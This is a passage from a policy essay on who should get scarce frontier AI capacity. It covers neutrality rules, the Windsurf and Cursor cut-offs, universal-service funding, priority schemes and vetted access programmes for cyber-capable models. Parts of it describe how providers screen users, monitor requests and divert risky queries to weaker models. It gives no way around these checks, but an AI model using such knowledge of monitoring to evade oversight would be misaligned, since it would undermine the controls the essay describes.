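Clause (c) would require providers to publish their prices, their discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on quality, including who gets priority. Providers could no longer offer secret volume discounts, and Anthropic might have to explain what its weekly allowances contain.

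Clause (d) lists the exceptions. A provider need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls, or those on federal sanctions, export-control or national-security lists. It may also obey laws, warrants and court orders. The last exception concerns malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and security incidents, and its wording looks like a mistake. Read literally, it means the statute does not require a provider to protect against such activity. It doesn't permit a provider to refuse service for that purpose, although Ramzanali and Rajan clearly want it to. A court might reach the same result through clause (a), because cutting off a fraudster is not unjust.

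The definitions in clause (e) are so broad that the duty would fall on a company of any size that offers a foundation model, and that term would cover a spam filter. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rule, but suggest the FTC or the FCC, possibly alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already restricts how the largest platforms treat firms that depend on them. But the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

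### Windsurf loses Claude

Ramzanali and Rajan built their case around Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool uses models from several providers. In April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

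*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025) gives the account of Windsurf, which Cognition later bought. Windsurf got less than a week's notice, even though it had been willing to pay for the capacity, and other suppliers of Claude could not cover its needs in that time. It ended free users' direct access to the models, leaving them to connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut its price for using Google's Gemini.

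Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf and cited limited computing as another. Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, while a spokesperson said Anthropic was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Anthropic's own Claude Code also competed with Windsurf, a motive the company didn't mention.

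A shortage of capacity would not justify Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf under a proration rule. If Anthropic had been 29% short, it could have cut every coding tool by 29%, but Windsurf lost nearly all its capacity. Later events also suggest that OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf was the reason. The deal collapsed in July, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, bought what remained of the company. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. Anthropic's chip shortage is unlikely to have eased in the same week.

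The rivalry reason is harder to judge. Ramzanali and Rajan are sure that their rule would have stopped Anthropic, but this depends on whether a company that OpenAI is about to own is "similarly situated" to other coding tools. Railway law supports their view, since the Supreme Court held in 1911 that a railway could not set its rates according to who owned the goods. But Anthropic faced a risk that a railway carrying a rival's coal does not, because OpenAI might have trained its models on Claude's answers. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to prevent this. Before cutting off Windsurf, Anthropic could have dealt with that risk through contractual limits on how Windsurf stored and shared Claude's answers.

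### Cursor keeps GPT

OpenAI planned a similar cut-off in 2026 but never carried it out. The customer was Cursor, a popular coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX bought in August for $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones.

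On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, with stronger protections on how SpaceX uses OpenAI's models and their output, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also reports the reversal. The investor Tunguz, writing before the new agreement, wrongly states that OpenAI cut Cursor off on 12 November.

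OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. It wrote that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. This is a better reason for refusing service than Anthropic's, because a common carrier can turn away a customer who breaks its rules. But OpenAI's complaints were about other Musk companies. It had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and accused it of nothing. Under a neutrality rule, OpenAI would have had to show that it treated other customers with similar owners the same way.

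Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice, while Windsurf had days. A law that set a minimum notice period without banning discrimination would have spared Windsurf much of the damage, and providers would find it hard to argue against.

### Competition and natural monopoly

One objection is that competition makes the duty unnecessary, because rivals will take customers whom a provider treats badly. Windsurf could steer its users to Gemini. According to Tunguz, Cursor responded to OpenAI's notice by pointing out that OpenAI handled only about 5% of its traffic and that Anthropic was increasing its supply of Claude.

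How much policymakers can rely on competition depends partly on whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. The argument for natural monopoly begins with training, which is a one-off cost, so the provider with the most customers can spread it over more of them. But inference doesn't get much cheaper with scale once the machines are full.

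Lawrence, a US antitrust official, observes in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that building a mobile network costs billions, yet AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile all compete in the United States.

Market shares also suggest a small group of rivals rather than a monopoly. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic took 40% of spending on access to models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023. US antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, and they call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. These four shares give about 2,830.

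Ramzanali and Rajan reply that start-ups may be at risk even if the leading company keeps changing. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each company in turn has power for a few months after a major release, long enough to ruin a start-up. This seems plausible for start-ups that need the best model, but less so for the many that could use the second best.

Common carriage never depended on monopoly. Towns had several inns, but innkeepers still had a duty to serve because a traveller arriving at nightfall couldn't shop around. A developer whose product is built on one model is in a similar position for the weeks it takes to switch. Competition protects customers least in a shortage, when they most need protection, because rival providers may be full too. Competition does make rate regulation hard to justify, but Ramzanali and Rajan don't ask for it.

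### Free speech

Providers could also claim a constitutional right to choose their customers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority agreed that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. An AI provider could argue that its model's answers are also its own expression, since it trains the model to answer in some ways and avoid others. Lawrence's comparison supports this argument, because a model produces content while a telephone network passively carries what people say.

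The neutrality rule, however, concerns who can buy and on what terms. A provider could still train its model to refuse any subject, or ban its use in autonomous weapons, provided the ban applied to every customer. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a fairly close precedent, the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers, because it regulated what the universities did rather than what they said. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett also questioned whether decisions that a company hands over to an AI system still express a human view.

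The speech claim would be strongest if a provider sold its model to one party's election campaign and refused the other's, but many people would also most want a duty to serve in that case. The Supreme Court ruled in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites with a message the designer rejected. A court would have to decide whether selling access to a model is more like designing a website or running a telephone line.

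### Investment

One objection to common carriage is that providers and their backers will build less if they can't choose whom to favour. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in Anthropic, and some of them also supply its computing. If priority access to Claude is part of what they hope to get in return, a ban on favouring investors makes investing less attractive. Fewer data centres would worsen the shortage for everyone, including the start-ups the rule is meant to protect.

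US broadband offers little evidence either way. In a preliminary ruling in the Sixth Circuit case, the chief judge wrote that the FCC had treated broadband companies as common carriers for only three of the previous 28 years. That is too short a time to learn much about networks that last for decades. Telephones offer better evidence. For years, Bell, the dominant US telephone company, refused to let customers attach other firms' equipment to its lines. After the FCC began to dismantle that rule in 1968, new firms entered the market and sold answering machines, fax machines and modems. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. After Bell was broken up in the 1980s, the industry produced more patents, and more varied ones. Bell's own laboratories produced no fewer high-quality patents than before.

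These gains came mostly from firms that built on the network, and Ramzanali and Rajan expect gains in AI to come from the same kind of firm. The gains are weaker evidence about the network itself, where Lawrence credits upgrades to competition between operators rather than to rules that made them share facilities. Breaking up a company is also a much stronger measure than a neutrality rule.

As a compromise, regulators have let the builders of new oil pipelines promise up to 90% of capacity to shippers who sign long-term contracts, provided that anyone could sign during a public offer period and that at least 10% stays open to everyone else. The contracts help pay for the pipeline. An AI provider could fund a data centre in the same way by offering Amazon and a start-up the same terms for reserved capacity, although few start-ups could afford to commit to much. A ban on discrimination alone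 would probably do little harm to investment, but proration at a capped price would do more because it cuts the provider's income by two thirds in the example.

### When security is the excuse

A narrow security exception may force a provider to sell a model with dangerous hacking skills to people it has good reason to suspect, while a broad one lets a provider call any unwelcome customer a risk. OpenAI's notice to Cursor shows how easily security concerns can mix with contractual and competitive ones. OpenAI cited broken contracts and its responsibility for the safe use of a more capable model, and Cursor's new owner was also OpenAI's competitor.

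Bell made the same kind of argument for its ban on outside equipment, saying that the ban protected the network from harm. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC ruled that Bell could prohibit only equipment that caused harm. Later, a standard plug replaced Bell's control over what customers could connect. The FCC thus kept the safety exception but stopped Bell from using it to exclude all competitors.

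A neutrality rule could treat AI in the same way. A provider could vet customers for identity, purpose and security, but it would have to publish the checks, apply them to its affiliates too, tell refused customers why, and give them a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic's remark about selling to OpenAI would not count as a security reason. OpenAI's complaint about Musk's companies might count as one, though the December 2026 agreement suggests that the two sides could fix the problem without cutting off access.

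Published checks won't settle every case. A provider may suspect a customer because of intelligence it can't reveal without helping other attackers. An independent regulator could examine that evidence in private, but it would need staff who understand the threat. It would also need to decide quickly, because a start-up can run out of money waiting for a ruling.

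## Universal service and priority for public uses

A neutrality rule would stop a provider from favouring its friends, but it wouldn't help people who can't pay the going price. The provider in the example could treat the 200 students exactly as it treats everyone else and still leave them without any units. Critics of that outcome usually appeal to the public interest. Some want everyone to have a minimum amount of AI, whatever they use it for. Others want certain work, such as treating patients, to come first when capacity runs short, which can conflict with guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

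### How the United States pays for basic phone service

Universal service is a policy of guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of a service at an affordable price. Until 1996, US regulators pursued it mostly by adjusting phone companies' prices, so that some customers paid more than their service cost and others paid less. In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan repeats a textbook example: a large New York brokerage firm that made many long-distance calls subsidised the local phone service of homeowners in Fishkill, a town up the Hudson. This worked because the phone companies were monopolies, so no competitor could offer the brokerage firm a price without the subsidy.

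In 1996 Congress replaced the hidden subsidies with an open one, the Universal Service Fund. Its Lifeline programme gives poor households a discount on their phone bills, usually $9.25 a month. The fund also supports networks in rural and other areas that are expensive to serve, discounts for schools and libraries (the E-Rate programme), and connections for rural health care.

Companies that carry calls between states pay for the fund. Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue. At 25%, a company with $100 million in revenue pays $25 million, which it may pass on to its customers.

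The Universal Service Fund contribution rate was 25.2% in early 2022. It reached 42% in the last quarter of 2026 (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*) and will be 48.3% in early 2027 (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). The fund itself has hardly grown. Adjusted for inflation, it charged companies $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024, according to Kagan. The rate has risen mainly because the charge falls on interstate and international voice revenue, which has shrunk.

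AI providers' revenue is growing fast, but a levy on it could run into the same problem. If the levy covered only sales of model access through APIs, providers could build more of their AI into finished products, and the rate on the remaining sales would have to rise.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, argued that the scheme was unconstitutional because Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC without setting a cap or a rate. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2025. Section 254 of the Communications Act tells the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which Kagan read as barring it from raising either less or more than the program needs. That limit is meaningful only because Congress also specified who should benefit and what kinds of service they should get. Congress could probably leave the size of an AI fund open too, if it were as specific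 about those two things.

The group won a narrower case in October 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) that the FCC never had authority to create the private company that runs the fund. The court also cancelled the charge for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026) point out in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that the ruling directly affects only that charge, but that its reasoning undermines a company that has run the fund for nearly 30 years. Consumer advocates plan to challenge the decision. An AI fund should have an administrator that Congress creates by name.

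### Would a frontier model qualify?

Section 254 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code lists what the FCC must consider before it supports a service. The service should be essential to education, public health or public safety, and a substantial majority of residential customers should already subscribe to it by choice. Telecommunications carriers should be deploying it in public networks, and supporting it should be consistent with the public interest. The FCC must also consider whether people can get it at affordable rates. The dissenting justices thought the FCC only had to weigh these factors against one another. Kagan treated the main criteria as separately mandatory, so a service that is essential to schools still fails if most households don't have it.

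Some AI probably is, or soon will be, essential to a clinic that relies on it to read scans. But apart from cyber defenders, few users could show that they need the newest frontier model instead of last year's.

The majority test is nearly impossible for a frontier model to pass, because such a model is new by definition, and Anthropic's free plan doesn't include Fable. An ordinary chatbot has a better chance, although the FCC would have to decide whether occasional users of a free chatbot "subscribe" to it. Kagan describes the policy as providing everyone with services "that most already had". Universal service therefore follows the market, usually by years, so a law of this kind can't give poor people the best model at the same time as rich people.

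The carrier requirement rules out all AI models, since AI companies don't run public telecommunications networks. To cover them, Congress would need to write a new statute, and it could decide whether to keep the majority test. Keeping it would make sense for a guarantee to every household, because the test prevents subsidies for products that few people have chosen.

Kagan notes in a footnote that a large enough subsidy could make even a luxury affordable, but the companies paying for it would then have to charge their other customers too much. In a chip shortage, reserving capacity for one group can raise prices for everyone else even without a levy, because there is less left for them to buy.

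Section 254 defines universal service as "an evolving level" of service that the FCC must revisit as technology improves. Kagan thought Congress had little choice about this, since a guarantee of a landline in every home would be obsolete by now. A definition that covered AI would need revisiting much more often. Lawrence observes that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while phone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade. An agency that took two years to update its definition would be guaranteeing access to a model that was no longer sold.

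Under a separate provision, the FCC may support services for schools, libraries and health care providers beyond the general definition, so the majority test need not hold them back. For-profit organisations don't qualify, even hospitals whose patients have urgent needs. Nor do schools with endowments above $50 million, and nobody may resell the service. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether this extra power raises constitutional problems. Even so, this part of section 254 would adapt best to AI, because a school or clinic may need a stronger model than a household does.

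### Tokens, a model generation or a price

A minimum could guarantee people a number of tokens, a model of a certain standard, or a low price. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* proposes a "Token Floor". Congress would create an AI Access Fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and each person would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. The money would come from a levy on large frontier providers or be redirected from existing universal service obligations. In the article's hypothetical example, Maria owns a taqueria in Laredo. Her landlord's lawyer and her insurer both use AI against her, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges.

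Tokens are easy to count but are a poor measure of AI use. Their price varies from model to model, and a model that reasons at length may use thousands of tokens on a question that another model answers in 200. If Maria can use her tokens on any model, the Treasury's bill for the same allowance will vary widely. It would be simpler to set her allowance in dollars, as Lifeline does for phone bills.

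Suppose a tenant gets $9.25 a month to spend on AI, the same amount as the Lifeline subsidy. At list prices, a 500-token question and a 1,000-token answer from Fable 5.2 cost 4.4 cents, so the money buys about 210 exchanges a month, or seven a day. That might not be enough to work through one bad lease. With a model that costs a tenth as much, she could have 70 a day, which is more than most people would want.

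Another option is to guarantee a low price. The essay *From Foodbanks to AI Banks* draws on the example of the United Kingdom, where people have had a right to request basic broadband since 2020 and internet companies offer cheaper "social tariffs" to people who are struggling financially. But a low price does little to help users when there isn't enough compute. Anthropic's free users pay nothing, and they still lost peak-hour capacity in March 2026. To work in a shortage, a guaranteed minimum has to include capacity at busy times.

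It would be better to define the guarantee by what the model must be able to do, such as explain a lease or draft a reply to an insurer, and to raise the standard every year. A guarantee based on model generation, such as a model no more than a year behind the frontier, would update without any agency's help, but models released in the same month can differ widely in ability. Providers could meet a standard based on ability with whichever qualifying model uses the fewest chips. If a model that needs a tenth of the compute is good enough for the students, their minimum takes up 20 units instead of 200.

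An older model is surely enough for Maria to translate a letter or plan a menu. It may also be enough against the landlord's lawyer, if it isn't too far behind. Many eviction disputes depend on dates, notices and receipts, and a model from last year can deal with those if it gets the documents. Under Section 254, people in rural areas should have services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. Applying this useful benchmark to AI would mean comparing Maria's model with what ordinary paying customers use, rather than with the best model. As long as cheap models trail the frontier by about a year, an older one can meet that standard. If the lag grew to several years, the argument for accepting one would be much weaker.

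### What the minimum does to the hospital

Suppose the government requires the provider to reserve 200 units an hour on its best model for the students. That leaves 800 units for the trading firm and the hospital. The firm wants 900 and will pay up to $8 each, so it outbids the hospital for all 800. The hospital, which previously got 100 units at the market price, gets none.

| | Market price | Minimum for students | Minimum plus hospital priority |
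|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | 900 | 800 | 500 |
| Hospital | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 200 students | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Worth to the buyers, per hour | $7,500 | $6,600 | $5,100 |

Half of what the students gain comes from the hospital. The market price rises from $3 to $8, because the firm is now competing for less than it wants. The provider therefore earns $6,400 an hour, more than twice what it earned before, even if the students pay nothing. A provider whose machines are full might have good commercial reasons to support a minimum like this one.

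If the government also lets the hospital buy first, at $3 a unit, the hospital gets its 300 units and the firm is left with 500. Measured by what buyers would pay, the result is worth $1,500 an hour less than with the minimum alone. The priority is still worthwhile if the hospital's units each do at least $8 worth of good, but someone has to judge whether they do, because the hospital's bid isn't enough to determine that.

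### Emergency calls, defence orders and supercomputers

Governments already rank uses of other scarce services. In the United States, people with certain emergency roles can sign up for priority on mobile networks. When the network is congested, dialing a short code before a number puts their call first in line for the next free channel. In 2000, the FCC defined five priority ranks, with national leaders at the top and disaster recovery at the bottom, and required carriers to leave a reasonable amount of capacity for the public. The system is cheap to run because few people qualify and the government checks their roles before an emergency.

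An AI provider could copy much of this. It could move a hospital's request to the front of the queue without interrupting answers already in progress. The hospital wouldn't wait long, because most answers take seconds or minutes, and a long agent job consists of many separate requests and can pause between them.

Defence orders give priority to purchases instead of people. Under rules that grew out of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can mark an order with one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX. A supplier must generally accept a rated order and deliver it ahead of ordinary ones if they conflict, and it can't charge the government more for doing so. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must then prioritize the order too. This last rule would matter for AI because the companies that rent chips to Anthropic may put their own needs first, and a hospital's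 priority with Anthropic would be worth less if Anthropic had no priority with those companies.

Scientists divide up supercomputer time by peer review. The US Department of Energy gives away up to about 60% of the time on its largest machines through a yearly competition called INCITE. Panels of researchers judge the scientific merit of each proposal, and specialists check that the applicants' software can make good use of the machine. Winners get a fixed amount of computing time. This makes sense for projects that can wait several months for a decision, but it is too slow for a hospital treating an emergency patient.

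The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) applies the same approach to AI. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other federal agencies and about two dozen companies and nonprofits. American researchers and teachers apply for computing time, data, software or access to models. The pilot has been far smaller than the full version, which a federal task force estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Companies donate some of the resources. At the launch, OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the effects of AI on society, and Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. A company can withdraw its donation when its own chips run short, which is when researchers would most need it.

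### Principles from medicine

Doctors have thought longest about who should come first. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel examined eight simple principles for dividing things like organs and vaccines:

- To treat people equally, hold a lottery or serve whoever comes first.
- To favour the worst off, treat the sickest first or the youngest first.
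- To do the most good, save the most lives or save the most years of life.
- To promote or reward usefulness, favour people who can help others or people who have already done so.

They concluded that no single principle is enough. Their "complete lives system" combines youngest first, the two principles about doing the most good, lotteries, and priority for people who will be useful to others in an emergency. It leaves out first come, first served because that favours people who are well informed and can travel. It also leaves out sickest first because that ignores how much good the treatment will do.

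Some of this applies poorly to AI. AI capacity divides easily, so there is little need for a lottery when everyone can have a share, and "youngest first" has no obvious meaning for a company. The objection to first come, first served is still strong, because a queue for AI favors whoever can afford software that resubmits requests all day.

The most useful part of medical triage is its concern with how much good a treatment will do. A hospital might use AI to spot sepsis early or to write better billing letters, and these tasks deserve very different priority. Priority should therefore be set for each task, based on how much worse the result would be with a cheaper model or an hour's delay. If last year's model spots sepsis just as well, the hospital has a strong claim to reliable service but a weak claim to a frontier model.

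Persad and his colleagues accepted usefulness to others as a reason for priority mainly in public health emergencies, such as when vaccinating the people who make vaccines. The equivalent for AI would be giving priority to engineers who use a new model to patch software that millions of people depend on. The same reasoning could cover some safety researchers, but almost anyone who promotes their work well could also claim it, so it needs to be applied as narrowly as it is in medicine.

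### Public compute, basic compute and national subscriptions

The usual argument for public spending on AI is that markets neglect work whose benefits spread widely. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) contrast a question about how bacteria resist antibiotics, which earns nothing for the person asking, with one about getting more clicks on an advert. They think providers' prices, limits and terms of service now determine who gets answers, and want some public allocation where private and social value differ most.

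They also estimate that US data centres could produce about 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth if they used 326 terawatt-hours of electricity for AI in 2028, at 2024 efficiency. This assumes that there are enough chips to use the electricity and that none of it goes to training, though they put training's share at 30% to 40%. Subtracting 40% for training leaves 135,000 tokens. Ten exchanges of 1,000 tokens a day would use about 7% of that, so a minimum of ordinary chat looks feasible even on a global scale, but a single agent job of 2 million tokens would use up about 15 days of a person's share.

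Public compute, meaning machines that a government owns or rents for public purposes, is the proposal that deals most directly with the neglect of research. It lets public bodies set their own priorities without imposing them on a provider. It doesn't necessarily ease the shortage, because a government that buys chips while factories are at full capacity takes them from another buyer. It also doesn't supply the best models, because their owners don't release the weights. Public machines can run open models, which are good enough for much academic work.

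Universal basic compute would go to individuals. On a podcast in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wondered whether everyone might one day get a share of a future model's computing, which they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. If each of the 200 students gets one unit that they value at $1, they will sell it when the market price is $3. The firm then ends up with 900 units and the hospital with 100, just as it would without the scheme, and each student has $3 per hour. The scheme then amounts to a cash transfer, and a government could send cash with less trouble. Section 254's ban on resale makes more sense if the aim is for people to use the service, as long as the provider can lend unused shares to other customers.

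Some governments have considered buying subscriptions. Estonia started a national programme in 2025 to give AI accounts to upper-secondary pupils, with about 20,000 pupils planned for the first year. The Guardian reported that August that Altman and the British technology secretary had discussed providing ChatGPT Plus to everyone in Britain for up to £2 billion, although the minister never took the idea very seriously. That is about £29 per resident, while a year of Plus at $20 a month costs around £180, so either OpenAI would have given a large discount or most people would not have signed up. Estonia's plan is much easier to defend, because a school system can train teachers to use the accounts and measure whether pupils learn anything.

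OpenAI has also argued for subsidies in general. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, it proposed a "Right to AI" that begins with a strong baseline for everyone, and compared AI to electricity. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) promotes a policy paper that returns to the idea. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, dates the 13-page paper to 6 April and reports that critics called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* objects that OpenAI wants governments to pay to expand its business.

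It is fair to object that companies would benefit from such a program, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. Phone companies defended the Universal Service Fund before the Supreme Court partly because they benefit from it. Because companies have this interest, a government shouldn't buy from one company on that company's terms. The Token Floor offers a good answer, which is to let people choose among certified models. Certification would then decide which companies get public money, so open models should be able to qualify too.

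### Cost, rank and checking

A Lifeline-sized discount of $9.25 a month for each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $30 billion a year, nearly four times what the whole Universal Service Fund spends. Limiting it to 40 million people on low incomes would cut the cost to about $4.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue, estimated from its compute costs, was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. A levy on Anthropic alone would have to be 6.5% to cover the smaller programme and 44% to cover the larger one. Free plans already give many people some AI, so much of the money in a programme for everybody would go to people who don't need it.

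Priority costs the public budget less, but it invites lobbying. During the Second World War, US agencies gave high ratings to so many orders that the ratings did little to show which were urgent. Officials added new top ranks, and those filled up as well. From 1943 the government relied on the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its own projects. An agency that wanted more for one project had to take it from another. An AI scheme could similarly give hospitals a fixed quantity of priority capacity and make them choose which tasks to spend it on. Without such a limit, banks and defence contractors, which have better lobbyists than hospitals, will argue that they are essential too.

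Someone has to check that people use priority for the purpose they claimed. A hospital could send its billing letters through the channel meant for patient care, and the provider could find out only by reading its requests, which contain medical records. The provider would intrude less if it gave priority to a particular program, such as a sepsis alarm with its own login, and audited a sample of its use afterwards. Charging full price for priority, as the defence system does, also discourages false claims, because a false claim then brings speed but no discount.

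Checks also burden the people a scheme is supposed to help. The FCC's *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (June 2026) proposed registering the consultants who help schools apply for discounted internet, making them file a certificate every year, and stopping them from charging a percentage of the money. Schools wouldn't need so many consultants if applying were easy. In February 2026, an FCC commissioner objected to stricter checks on Lifeline, arguing that the agency was making it harder for poor households to get the discount. For an AI minimum worth $9.25 a month, an occasional payment to someone who doesn't qualify may well do less harm than a form that keeps Maria from applying, but a hospital's priority over 300 units an hour is worth enough to justify an audit.

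## Trust verification and structured access

Trust verification means checking an applicant's identity, purpose and security before granting access. It is one part of structured access, which lets people use a model through controlled channels, with limits on who may use it, how, and for what. A provider has reason to check users first when a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. It can audit a hospital's claim to priority access afterward, because a false claim only pushes other users down the queue.

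### Between open release and withholding

Toby Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents structured access as a middle course between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. Publishing the weights lets anyone study and use the model, but the developer can no longer see or stop harmful uses. If the developer keeps the model private, outsiders can't check it for dangers and nobody gets its benefits. Shevlane's example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that people used by sending requests to a copy on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI set the rules, such as a ban on targeted political advertising, and could monitor use and cut off anyone who broke them.

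The main advantage of structured access is that a provider hosting its model can narrow or withdraw access when harm appears, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Shevlane cites the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to undo them.

A paywall also controls access, but it lets in anyone who pays. OpenAI, by contrast, tells customers that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee entry to its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's two top models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and have the same list price. Any paying customer can use Fable, but only vetted cyber defenders and life scientists can use Mythos.

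### What an applicant has to show

A small firm that tests hospitals' networks by breaking into them with permission would apply for access to Mythos under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

Anthropic first checks identity by asking the firm for its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying may also have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. This makes it harder to invent a company and gives Anthropic someone to hold responsible.

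Next, the firm has to show its purpose. It does offensive security work, so it needs the middle tier, Red Team Access, and evidence that it does this work for a living. A recent credit for reporting a software flaw or a recognised accreditation would be enough. A firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Purpose is the hardest thing to check because a criminal can also have the skill and track record that this evidence proves.

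Then Anthropic asks about security, because thieves can steal from an honest firm. The firm must attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, background checks, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic enforces some of these requirements through software and relies on the firm's word for others.

After approval, Anthropic monitors use. By default it keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days so that people can review what its automated filters flag. It may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Monitoring can catch misuse that the application didn't reveal, because an attacker has to send requests to the model. But an attacker who already has a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can still use it after Anthropic closes the account.

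The firm also works for clients, which requires a second approval. Its staff may use Mythos on a client's behalf, but the client can receive only finished work that staff have reviewed.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. An applicant that qualifies for the lowest tier gets it in the meantime, and one that fails can reapply after seven days.

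### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to partners it had picked itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners for the April launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations behind critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

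A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's safeguards sent some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, and the company accepted that they would also divert some legitimate security work. Anthropic screens the questions Fable users ask, while for Mythos it screens the users themselves. The filters seem to affect other users little. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

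In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks. Its programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a physical security key.

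The larger step is from Blue to Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them without Blue access and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. An independent researcher who does this kind of work therefore gains almost nothing from Blue approval.

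OpenAI's criteria are also less objective than it promised, because they include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires a judgement of merit. But OpenAI approves every verified US government body for Blue, at half price.

Google's programme, Fairwind, began in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced more than 650 partners, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure operators and core technology platforms. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model, and CodeMender, an agent that writes and tests fixes. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record and forbids partners to share or sell access.

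| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
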